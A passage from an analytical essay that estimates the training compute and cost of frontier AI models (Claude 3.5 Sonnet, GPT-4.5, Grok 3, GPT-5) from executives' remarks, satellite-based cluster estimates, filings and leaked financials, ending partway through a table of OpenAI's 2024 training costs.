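Anthropic's remark agrees with the best outside estimate, but it is so loose that most sensible guesses would have agreed with it too. Epoch AI estimates from the model's test scores that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the training cost "a few $10M's", which could mean anything from about 5 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The comparison is still useful because the two figures seem to be independent, unlike those in most of the comparisons for GPT-4.

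### What Amodei wrote

Dario Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in response to excitement over two Chinese models. DeepSeek had released V3 about a month earlier and R1, a reasoning model, the week before, and Nvidia's share price had fallen about 17%. People said DeepSeek had done for $6 million what had cost American companies billions, which seemed to weaken the case for restricting chip exports to China. Amodei argued that the restrictions now mattered even more. Willison linked to the essay on 29 January 2025 and had not seen its details about Claude 3.5 Sonnet anywhere before.

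Amodei called Sonnet a "mid-sized model" and declined to give its exact cost. He wrote that Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months earlier, which means between late January and late April 2024. He also denied a rumour that its training had involved a larger or more expensive model.

The denial matters for any compute estimate based on test scores. If a larger model had written training text for Sonnet, Sonnet's scores would partly reflect that model's compute, and the estimate would overstate the compute used in Sonnet's own run.

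Anthropic's description of the model as "mid-sized" is less useful. Anthropic sold its Claude 3 models in three sizes, with Sonnet in the middle, but it didn't publish parameter counts. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would fit a model with 400 billion active parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion trained on 60 trillion. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI has also estimated the sizes of closed models from how fast they produce text and what they cost to use. Even a good size estimate would leave the number of training tokens unknown.

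### Which way would he have leaned?

Amodei wanted to show that DeepSeek's savings were ordinary. A lower cost for Sonnet would make those savings look smaller, so he had a reason to choose a low figure.

He could do that without writing anything false by leaving out experiments, failed runs and salaries, and he probably did leave them out. The $6 million he was comparing with covers only DeepSeek's final run, and in a footnote he separates the cost of training one model from the much higher cost of a company's research. This narrow definition is convenient for an outsider estimating the final run's compute, because there are no other costs to subtract.

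Amodei's wording also limits how far he could have understated the cost. "A few $10M's" might cover $80 million, but hardly $200 million, and plenty of people at Anthropic would have known if he had understated it that much. He took some care over figures elsewhere in the essay, correcting his own earlier statement that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s because the reports had described a mixture of three Nvidia chips.

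In June 2024, Dario Amodei had put the cost of training a model at roughly $100 million. His later figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is lower, as one would expect if the argument over DeepSeek influenced it, but the earlier figure was a round number for models in general.

Although Amodei wouldn't give an exact cost, his argument implies an upper limit. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year, so that by January 2025 a model as good as Sonnet should cost a third or a quarter as much. He thought DeepSeek-V3 was worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two on the same scale. If DeepSeek had merely kept up with the trend, V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. Amodei then wrote that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". Since he knew what Sonnet had cost, this implies that it was no more than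 about eight times DeepSeek's figure:

8 × $6 million = $48 million

This upper limit is uncertain because every number in the argument is rounded, and because Amodei had most to gain from a low cost in this passage. He also accepted that DeepSeek had spent "a good deal less" than Anthropic, so Sonnet must have cost well over $6 million. The essay as a whole most naturally suggests a cost between $20 million and $48 million.

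### Converting the remark into FLOP

The table starts with a cautious reading of "a few", $40 million to $80 million, and assumes that Anthropic used H100s.

| | Low case | High case | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $40 million | $80 million | 2x |
| Price per GPU-hour | $4 | $2 | 2x |
| Utilization | 30% | 50% | 1.7x |
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2x |
| Training compute | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 13x |

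In the low case, $40 million buys 10 million GPU-hours, and each chip runs at 30% of its 16-bit peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s. In the high case, $80 million buys 40 million GPU-hours, and each chip runs at 50% of a peak twice as high.

No single assumption accounts for most of the width of this range. But "a few" could also start at $20 million, which lowers the bottom of the range to 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Uncertainty about the cost then widens the range by a factor of four, more than any of the technical unknowns, so Anthropic could have narrowed it more by giving a more precise cost than by naming its chips.

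The 8-bit assumption is the least likely of the four. It implies that each chip did 990 trillion useful operations a second. Meta got about 400 trillion from its H100s with 16-bit numbers, and DeepSeek got about 340 trillion from its H800s even though it did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits. If Anthropic used 16-bit numbers, the top of the range falls to 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Amodei didn't say which chips Anthropic used, and they may not have been H100s. The company rents computing from Amazon and Google, which both design their own AI chips. The conversion depends on how many operations a dollar buys. A dollar spent on the older A100s buys about half as many as a dollar spent on H100s, so every result in the table would roughly halve if Anthropic used A100s. Google's TPU v4, with a peak of 275 trillion FLOP/s, would have to rent for about 56 cents an hour to match the operations per dollar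 of an H100 at $2, assuming equal utilization. Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic and may have charged it unusually low prices, which would raise the results.

### Did Epoch AI make its estimate first?

Anthropic's remark on Claude 3.5 Sonnet very probably agrees with outside estimates, though the number is harder to date than the method. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) still gave Claude 3 as an example of a model with unknown training compute.

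Epoch AI studied how fast training compute was growing in China and elsewhere, using a snapshot of its database from 7 January 2025, 22 days before Willison's post about the essay. The database had no figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, so the researchers imputed the compute of 11 such models from their benchmark scores. They left the results out of the main database because they considered them more speculative than most of its entries. The study doesn't include the value for Sonnet, and the researchers may have imputed it some time after taking the snapshot.

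Epoch AI quotes Amodei's remark next to the figure of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in its later list of models above 10^25 FLOP, so it knew of the remark when it wrote the entry. It could in principle have adjusted the figure to fit the remark, and its general procedure does allow researchers to combine benchmark evidence with other information about a developer's resources.

Two things suggest that Epoch didn't base its Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimate on Anthropic's remark. First, Epoch says it imputed that figure from benchmark scores, whereas it says it based the figure for the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a comment by Anthropic about cost. Second, Anthropic's comments on the two models were almost identical, yet Epoch's figure for the newer model is slightly lower, at 3.4 × 10^25. If Epoch had converted both comments in the same way, the newer model's figure would probably have been the same or higher.

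Sonnet also suits the method well because Anthropic trained it at about the same time that Meta was training its Llama 3 models, which set the standard of efficiency for Epoch's fit. However, Anthropic released an improved version under the same name in October 2024. Epoch has a single entry for both, and the newer version's higher scores would have raised the estimate.

### How close is the match?

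The answer depends on how one reads "a few $10M's". The table uses the geometric mean as the middle of each range.

| Reading of the remark | Range in FLOP | Middle | Epoch AI's 3.6 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 to $80 million, 16-bit or 8-bit | 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 1.1 times lower |
| $20 to $80 million, 16-bit | 5.3 × 10^24 to 7.1 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1.9 times higher |
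| $20 to $48 million, 16-bit | 5.3 × 10^24 to 4.3 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.4 times higher |

The match in the first row looks almost perfect only because that row leaves out the lowest-cost reading of the remark and includes an unlikely number format. The last row uses the limit implied by Amodei's argument and is probably the fairest. It gives a ratio of about 2.4, close to the method's average error of 2.2. Epoch's figure is within the range in all three rows.

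In its note on Claude Opus 4, a later and larger model, Epoch AI says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took around 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The listed figure is near the top of that range.

Epoch's estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP can also be converted to dollars and compared with Anthropic's remark. At Meta's 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip, that much compute takes 25 million H100-hours, which cost $50 million at $2 an hour and $100 million at $4. Only the lower cost fits the remark comfortably.

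Anthropic's remark could have contradicted the estimate. The method's 90% error range is a factor of up to 5.0, so the true compute could have been as low as 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP or as high as 1.8 × 10^26. At $2 an hour, those amounts would cost about $10 million and $250 million, and neither is "a few $10M's". At $4 an hour, the low end would just about qualify. So the remark is decent evidence that the estimate isn't several times too low, and weaker evidence that it isn't several times too high.

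But much cruder estimates would also have agreed with the remark. Ignoring the test scores and assuming that Anthropic used as much compute as Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B would have given 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Copying the leaked GPT-4 total would have given 2.15 × 10^25, which is closer to the middle of the range in the last two rows than Epoch's figure is. Epoch's imputed figures for other closed models of the period run from 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o, and any of these would have fit the remark too. The remark therefore supports the idea that leading chat models of early 2024 took a few times 10^25 FLOP, but it hardly shows that Epoch can use test scores to distinguish how much compute each of them took.

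### Was Anthropic more efficient than the open developers?

If Anthropic had better methods than the open developers, it would have spent less on training Sonnet than one would estimate from the model's scores. Amodei's remark is one of the few pieces of evidence that could show this.

His essay gives some idea of how large such a lead might be. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements that act like extra compute, many worth a factor of about 1.2, some 2, and a rare one 10. If Anthropic had found a single twofold improvement that the open developers lacked, Sonnet would have taken 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.6 × 10^25. At Meta's speed and $2 per GPU-hour, that training run would cost about $25 million.

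Both $25 million and $50 million count as "a few $10M's". The implied limit of $48 million slightly favours the lower figure, as does the 2.4 ratio in the table, but a rental price of $1.80 an hour would bring the higher one under the limit. Even a threefold lead would be compatible with the remark if Anthropic paid a high price of $4 an hour for its chips, since 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would then cost $33 million. Outsiders could have learned a good deal from an exact cost about how far ahead of the open developers Anthropic was, which may be one reason Amodei withheld it.

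### What the remark ruled out

The remark settled the argument over whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost billions of dollars. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* reported the remark as a correction to recent claims that the model had.

Outsiders could have rejected the claims that Sonnet cost billions without hearing from Amodei. At $2 an hour per H100, $1 billion buys 500 million GPU-hours, so a three-month run would have needed about 230,000 H100s. That is more than twice as many as xAI had installed in Memphis by July 2024, when Sonnet was already on sale. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. No serious outside estimate of Sonnet's compute implied a cost in the billions, so ruling out such a cost did little to test the estimates.

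The remark is too imprecise to settle the questions on which estimators might disagree. It doesn't show whether Sonnet took more compute than GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 405B, because both models' totals fall inside all three ranges. It also doesn't quite establish that Sonnet was above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Most of the range is above that threshold, but a $20 million run on expensive chips would be well below it.

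### Later remarks

Anthropic's next comment on the cost of a single model came about a month later and was hardly more exact. After Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, published an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic told him that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", and that future models would be much bigger. Mollick included this in a correction, which Willison (2025) reposted on 2 March.

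The comment's cost figure is as vague as Amodei's, but the comment also gives a ceiling in FLOP, which is unusual and requires no assumptions about prices or chips. The ceiling probably applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet too, since companies seldom use less compute for a model's successor, and it would rule out the top of the widest range for that model. The comment carries less authority than Amodei's signed essay, though, because it came from an unnamed person at Anthropic and reached the public through Mollick. "Would not be considered" is also loose wording, and a run of 7 or 8 × 10^25 FLOP might still satisfy it.

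Epoch AI used this comment to calculate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its listed estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 is almost exactly the geometric mean of that range. The estimate can't serve as a check on Anthropic's comment because it was derived from that comment. Epoch would probably have reached a similar figure from Amodei's nearly identical words about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its estimate for that model from test scores is only 6% higher than the 3.4 × 10^25 listed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

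Converting a cost of this kind has become harder for newer models. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. At that scale, reinforcement learning would barely change a total in the tens of millions. But he added that companies were quickly raising this spending towards hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. For a later model, an outsider would have to know whether a stated cost included reinforcement learning and how large that stage was.

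Anthropic doesn't seem to have given a more exact cost for any single model since. Epoch AI had no comment on cost to work from for the Claude 4 models, so it extrapolated from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It started from an estimate of 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP for that model, supposed that Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version, and estimated 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP for the larger Opus 4. It grades both Claude 4 estimates "Speculative". If Claude 3.5 Sonnet took only 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimates for its successors are probably too high as well.

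## What does a reported cluster size say about a training run?

A reported cluster size normally sets an upper limit on a training run's compute. That limit is usually well above what the run actually used, because a run may use only some of the chips, for some of the time and well below their peak speed.

xAI's first cluster in Memphis had 100,000 H100s. At their 16-bit peak, that many chips could do 7.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. At 30 to 50% utilization, they would do between 2.3 and 3.8 × 10^26. A run on half the chips for 45 days would use a quarter as many operations, or as few as 5.8 × 10^25. The reported cluster size is therefore consistent with runs whose compute differs by a factor of almost seven, and a longer run or 8-bit arithmetic would widen the range.

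Companies commonly train models on only part of a cluster. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on two-thirds of its cluster, and xAI reported jobs on "150K+" chips in February 2025, when it had about 200,000 running. Lee's figure of 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month at Microsoft's Atlanta site describes the site's capacity, and a company with that much capacity may well prefer many experiments to one enormous run.

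The ceiling fails altogether if a company spreads a run over several clusters, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

### GPT-4.5 and the Arizona cluster

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI started from the cluster to estimate the cost of the model's final training run, because it had better evidence about the chips and the duration than about the number of operations. It gave each input a low and a high value, the 10th and 90th percentiles of what it thought likely. The table shows these values multiplied together.

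| | Low | High | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 1.8 |
| Chip-days | 3.6 million | 16.5 million | 4.6 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 | 2 |
| Cost | $130 million | $1.19 billion | 9.2 |

All three inputs come from outside OpenAI. Epoch AI based the number of chips on its own analysis of satellite images of Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third party's estimate. It judged that training probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. The prices fall on either side of the usual market rate of about $2 an hour.

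The factor of nine somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median cost is about $390 million, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are about $205 million and $750 million, which still differ by a factor of 3.7.

The estimate of training compute also depends on utilization, which is uncertain. Assuming 16-bit numbers and utilization of 30% in the low case and 50% in the high case, the range is 9.2 × 10^25 to 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The middle values for chips and days, at Meta's speed of 400 trillion FLOP/s per H100, give 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate from benchmark scores, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is below this range. At Meta's speed, 40,000 chips would reach that figure in only 46 days. The hardware evidence therefore supports the suspicion that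 the benchmark method underestimates GPT-4.5's training compute.

Later evidence about the site, however, fits the hardware estimate less well. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, updated in July 2026, dates the opening of the first building to April 2023 and the second to January 2025. On that timeline, the site had the equivalent of only 29,000 H100s while GPT-4.5 was training and 58,000 afterwards, so even the low value of 40,000 was too high for Goodyear alone. The dates are approximate because Epoch AI interpolated them between satellite images, but the second building would have had to open about eight months earlier to be ready in May 2024.

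A remark from inside OpenAI may explain the gap. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that the compute needed for the model's pre-training "was not available as part of one cluster", so OpenAI had to train across several. He gave no chip count, but his remark means that the Arizona site was probably only part of the hardware. An outsider who measured that site perfectly and treated it as the upper limit could have set the limit too low. That limit would have been 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 29,000 chips ran for 165 days at Meta's speed.

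OpenAI's total stock of chips gives a safer limit on the size of a run. Epoch AI estimates that the company used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024, which suggests about 200,000 in mid-2024. A run on 100,000 would have taken about half of them while OpenAI was also serving ChatGPT and running experiments. The upper end of Epoch AI's range is therefore possible, but seems less likely than the lower end.

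### Announced, observed and filed sizes of Colossus

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announces its clusters itself. It calls its two Memphis sites Colossus and Colossus 2. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and then prepared to sell shares to the public, so the sites also appear in a document with legal weight, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June. Outsiders can compare Musk's announcements with the filing and with pictures taken from above.

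Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out how a picture becomes a number of chips:

1. Researchers identify the cooling equipment outside the buildings, count the units and fans, and estimate how much heat it can remove.
2. They divide by an allowance for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The result is the IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment.
3. They infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time, unless the company has disclosed it.
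4. They divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

Epoch AI expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Larger errors happen when someone misidentifies the equipment. At Microsoft's Wisconsin site, Epoch AI first mistook a set of air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

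Epoch AI gives cluster sizes in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the cluster's peak 8-bit speed. This unit allows comparison across chip types, but it can differ from the number of chips. Colossus 1, for example, has about 230,000 chips and 276,000 H100-equivalents.

SpaceX's and Epoch AI's accounts of Colossus 1 agree well. SpaceX says it brought about 100,000 H100s online there in 122 days, with about 130 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, and 122 days later is 24 August. Its timeline shows 25,000 H100s running on 11 August and 100,000 on 2 September, with 139 megawatts of IT power. So the 100,000 chips that xAI was supposed to have installed by July were probably not all usable until several weeks later.

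A statement from Anthropic also supports the later total. Musk's breakdown of the chips adds up to 230,000, and when Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site, it said the site had more than 220,000. Anthropic presumably got the number from SpaceX, but its figure is stronger evidence than a repetition of Musk's because it had to pay for the chips.

In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt-scale training cluster and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April, according to Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world to exceed the 1*. But Epoch AI's researchers published a satellite image that showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

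| | Announced | Outside evidence | Filed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, summer 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 by 2 September | About 100,000 H100s, 130 MW |
| Colossus 2, January 2026 | 1 GW | Cooling for about 350 MW | First cluster: about 110,000 GB200s, 210 MW |
| Colossus 2, April 2026 | 1.5 GW, as a forecast | Cooling consistent with the filing | With second cluster: about 220,000 chips, 430 MW |
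| Colossus 2, June 2026 | | Cooling for about 850 MW | With next phase, once complete: at least 440,000 chips, over 830 MW |

The filing gives no dates for the Colossus 2 clusters. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matched them to satellite images, and its timeline shows only the first running in January. If so, Musk's figure of one gigawatt was nearly five times the 210 megawatts in his company's later filing. In June, SpaceX still had to combine Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 to reach "approximately 1.0 gigawatt". The clusters it listed at Colossus 2, plus roughly 300 megawatts for Colossus 1, add up to about 730 megawatts, so SpaceX probably counted part of the next phase or rounded up generously.

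The estimate from the satellite image was much closer. Cooling has to handle more than the computing equipment, and with Epoch AI's usual allowances, 350 megawatts of cooling could serve 250 to 350 megawatts of IT power. That was 1.0 to 1.5 times what Epoch AI now thinks was running. Some overestimate is expected because a company installs cooling before it installs all the chips. In 2025, SemiAnalysis noted a similar lag at the same site between having a working data centre and having working GPUs. At the time, xAI still had to raise the money for the chips.

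Epoch AI's current figures for Colossus 2 no longer provide an independent check on SpaceX's filing, however, because they are based on it. Epoch AI multiplied SpaceX's numbers by 1.14, its standard allowance for computing equipment other than the AI servers, to get 239 megawatts of IT power for the first cluster, 490 for the first two and 946 with the next phase.

The cooling and the power supply are better checks. Epoch AI calculated in June that the site had enough cooling for about 850 megawatts of IT power and enough electricity for about 900. Cleanview estimated from mid-May satellite images that the site had 59 gas turbines, with a generating capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts. It says these turbines supply all of Colossus 2's power, so they limit what the site can run. The cooling and power equipment for the next phase was therefore in place, but this doesn't show whether the chips were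 in place too. Epoch AI now expects the site to reach 1.5 gigawatts in early 2027, about ten months after Musk's date.

SpaceX's count of 110,000 GB200s is also ambiguous, because a GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs. SpaceX was probably counting single GPUs, which is how Epoch AI reads the figure. SpaceX's 210 megawatts allows 1.9 kilowatts for each of the 110,000, while the older H100s in Colossus 1 needed 1.3 kilowatts each. If SpaceX had been counting superchips, there would be 220,000 GPUs, and each would use about 0.95 kilowatts, less than an H100.

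### From Colossus to Grok 3

For Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, outsiders had a compute ratio as well as a cluster size. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* quotes Musk's statement that pre-training had taken ten times as much compute as Grok 2. Grok 2 is also a closed model, so the ratio doesn't give a total. The article inferred from the timing that xAI had used the 100,000 H100s in Memphis, which Musk's post did not mention.

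A more useful figure came with Grok 3's release. xAI had used 200 million GPU-hours, according to Smartprix's *xAI Announces Grok 3 AI Model Trained With 200 Million GPU-Hours*. That equals 83 days on 100,000 chips. The same chips could have worked for about 400 million hours between the cluster's completion on 2 September and the model's release in mid-February. An estimate that assumed the whole cluster spent all that time on Grok 3 would have been about double the reported GPU-hours, before any error in the assumed utilization.

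R&D World compared Grok 3's 200 million GPU-hours with about 31 million for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta performed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in its 31 million, so at the same rate Grok 3 would have taken 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI lists 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3, 1.9 times as much.

| Basis for converting 200 million GPU-hours | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Same work per hour as Llama 3.1 405B | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
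| 16-bit numbers, 30 to 50% utilization | 2.1 to 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 8-bit numbers, 30 to 50% utilization | 4.3 to 7.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

If the number of hours is right, Epoch AI's total implies that each chip did about 640 trillion useful operations a second. That would be 65% of the 16-bit peak, which is implausibly high for such a large cluster, or 32% of the 8-bit peak, which is ordinary. Epoch AI believes that most leading developers now train in 8 bits, so its figure is reasonable. But DeepSeek-V3, the best-documented large 8-bit training run, reached only about 340 trillion on similar chips. At that speed, Grok 3's training would have used 2.4 × 10^26 operations, almost the same as the Llama-based figure.

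Grok 3's true training total is probably between 2 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Anywhere in that range, it would still be the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26, but the second digit in "4.6" is not very reliable.

Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 has the same uncertainty. Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3, assumed how much xAI had scaled up, and estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It calls xAI's public statements "often vague". At Llama's rate of work per H100-hour, 246 million hours would give only 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

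SpaceX's filing doesn't settle such questions, because its account of the clusters doesn't give the number of chips, duration or utilization for any Grok model's training run. SpaceX says only that Colossus 2 is training Grok 5 and that future models should reach several trillion parameters.

### More chips and a smaller run

An estimate of GPT-5's training compute based on OpenAI's hardware would probably have been far too high. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that trend. At the speed Meta achieved per H100, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 could have performed 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Both the trend and the hardware were consistent with a model far larger than GPT-4.5.

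Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI did a smaller training run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on post-training, the stages that follow. Around September 2024, they found methods for training models to reason that made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer use about a tenth of the pre-training compute and get the same performance.

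Epoch AI gives the example of a model like GPT-4.5, with $200 million spent on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would produce equal performance. These figures are only illustrative. In a footnote, Epoch AI puts the cost of GPT-4.5 slightly below the $500 million it estimates for Grok 4. The tenfold reduction in pre-training is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

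This shows why OpenAI could have used less compute for GPT-5. Epoch AI suggests OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, since reasoning training needs many experiments and specially prepared data, and both become more demanding with a bigger model. Meanwhile, OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic in coding. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a common name for the improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI also notes that most of the best models since GPT-4 were trained with less than three times GPT-4's compute, so a modest run for GPT-5 would have been normal.

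All of this evidence is circumstantial. Epoch AI cites no confirmation from OpenAI, and OpenAI does not appear to have given one. OpenAI also has not published the training compute of either model.

Epoch AI is still likely to be right that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because its estimates leave a wide margin. It put GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, at 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-5 was built on a model at the top of that range and OpenAI used as much compute again on post-training, the total would be 1 × 10^26 FLOP. That is well below the middle estimate of 2.7 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5 and just above the bottom of its range. Epoch AI would be wrong only if GPT-4.5 were near the low end of its estimates or GPT-5 were built on a much larger model than Epoch AI supposes. OpenAI's prices are some evidence against a small GPT-4.5, since it charged 10 to 15 times as much per token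 for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o.

The claim concerns only the final run. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, if experiments are included. On that view, the extra chips were used for experiments, which a cluster size can't distinguish from a final run. Epoch AI also considers the case of a large model that writes training text for a smaller one. If GPT-4.5 did this for GPT-5, adding GPT-4.5's training compute to GPT-5's total would put GPT-5 ahead.

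### Who uses which chips in 2026

The best current data cover whole companies. OpenAI has disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into H100-equivalents by assuming which Nvidia chips OpenAI had. For other companies, it draws on disclosures, financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres. The table combines Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates with the descriptions in its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

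| Developer | Main chips and where they come from | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nvidia, rented from Microsoft, Oracle and others | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Google's own TPUs | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia, all rented | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
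| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Mostly Meta's own GPUs, some rented | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Nvidia, mostly at the two Colossus sites | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because its chips are mostly at two well-studied sites. Google and Meta are harder to estimate because they also use their chips to serve cloud customers and to choose what appears in people's feeds, and outsiders don't know the split.

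The Anthropic figure comes from an internal OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 70% of OpenAI's own. Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic is 68% of its median for OpenAI, but Epoch used the memo as evidence, so the match doesn't show that the memo was right.

Renting has made it harder to tell from a cluster's owner whose models it trains. Anthropic has probably had all of Colossus 1 since about June 2026, and it shares Colossus 2 with SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor. Microsoft indicated in May that it had trained MAI-Thinking-1 at Goodyear, the site outsiders associate with OpenAI. Satellite images can't show whose job is running, and Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a data centre or how much of it they use. Its database of individual sites also covers only about 46% (range 30 to 79%) of the world's working AI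 compute.

Even an exact count of a company's chips now sets only a very high upper limit on the size of a training run. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development. At Meta's speed per H100, half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year could do about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, more than five times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI has trained anything near that size, since Epoch AI has had little data on the training compute of closed leading models released after early 2025.

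## What do leaked accounts and stock-market filings add?

Financial accounts are more reliable than most inside figures, but they cover a whole company's computing and rarely give figures for a single model. They can also be used to test some of the leaks. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its accounts suggest that earlier leaks understated its 2025 computing bill by only about 7%.

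### OpenAI's $5 billion of research computing

OpenAI shared financial documents with investors in September 2024, and The Information and The New York Times reported their contents. Epoch AI took three figures for 2024 from those reports: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research computing. OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years", so the $1 billion was one year's share of a larger total.

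Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which raises the figure for research computing OpenAI bought in 2024 from $1 billion to $2 billion. It then added the $3 billion for training, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research, for a total of $5 billion in research and development (R&D). The total would be $4 billion without the adjustment to research computing, or $7 billion with a four-year period.

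The documents included projections for the last quarter of the year, so Epoch AI checked the totals against other evidence. OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024 and was losing a lot of money, which fits a computing bill of around $6 billion. Spending $1.8 billion on inference would leave a margin of about 50%, which is also plausible. The inference figure probably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

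Very little of the $5 billion seems to have gone to final training runs. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of the models that OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025, a window that allows for the delay between training and release. The table converts Epoch AI's FLOP ranges to dollars, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta achieved on H100s.

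| Model | Epoch AI's range | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Estimated directly in dollars | $130 million to $1.19 billion |
| GPT-4o | 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $14 to $69 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | $1.4 to $14 million |
| Sora Turbo, a video model | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP | $1.4 to $139 million |
| Reasoning models such as o1 | 1 to 30% of their base models' compute | Up to $25 million |
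| Others, mostly updates of GPT-4o | 1 to 100% of GPT-4o's compute | Up to $69 million |

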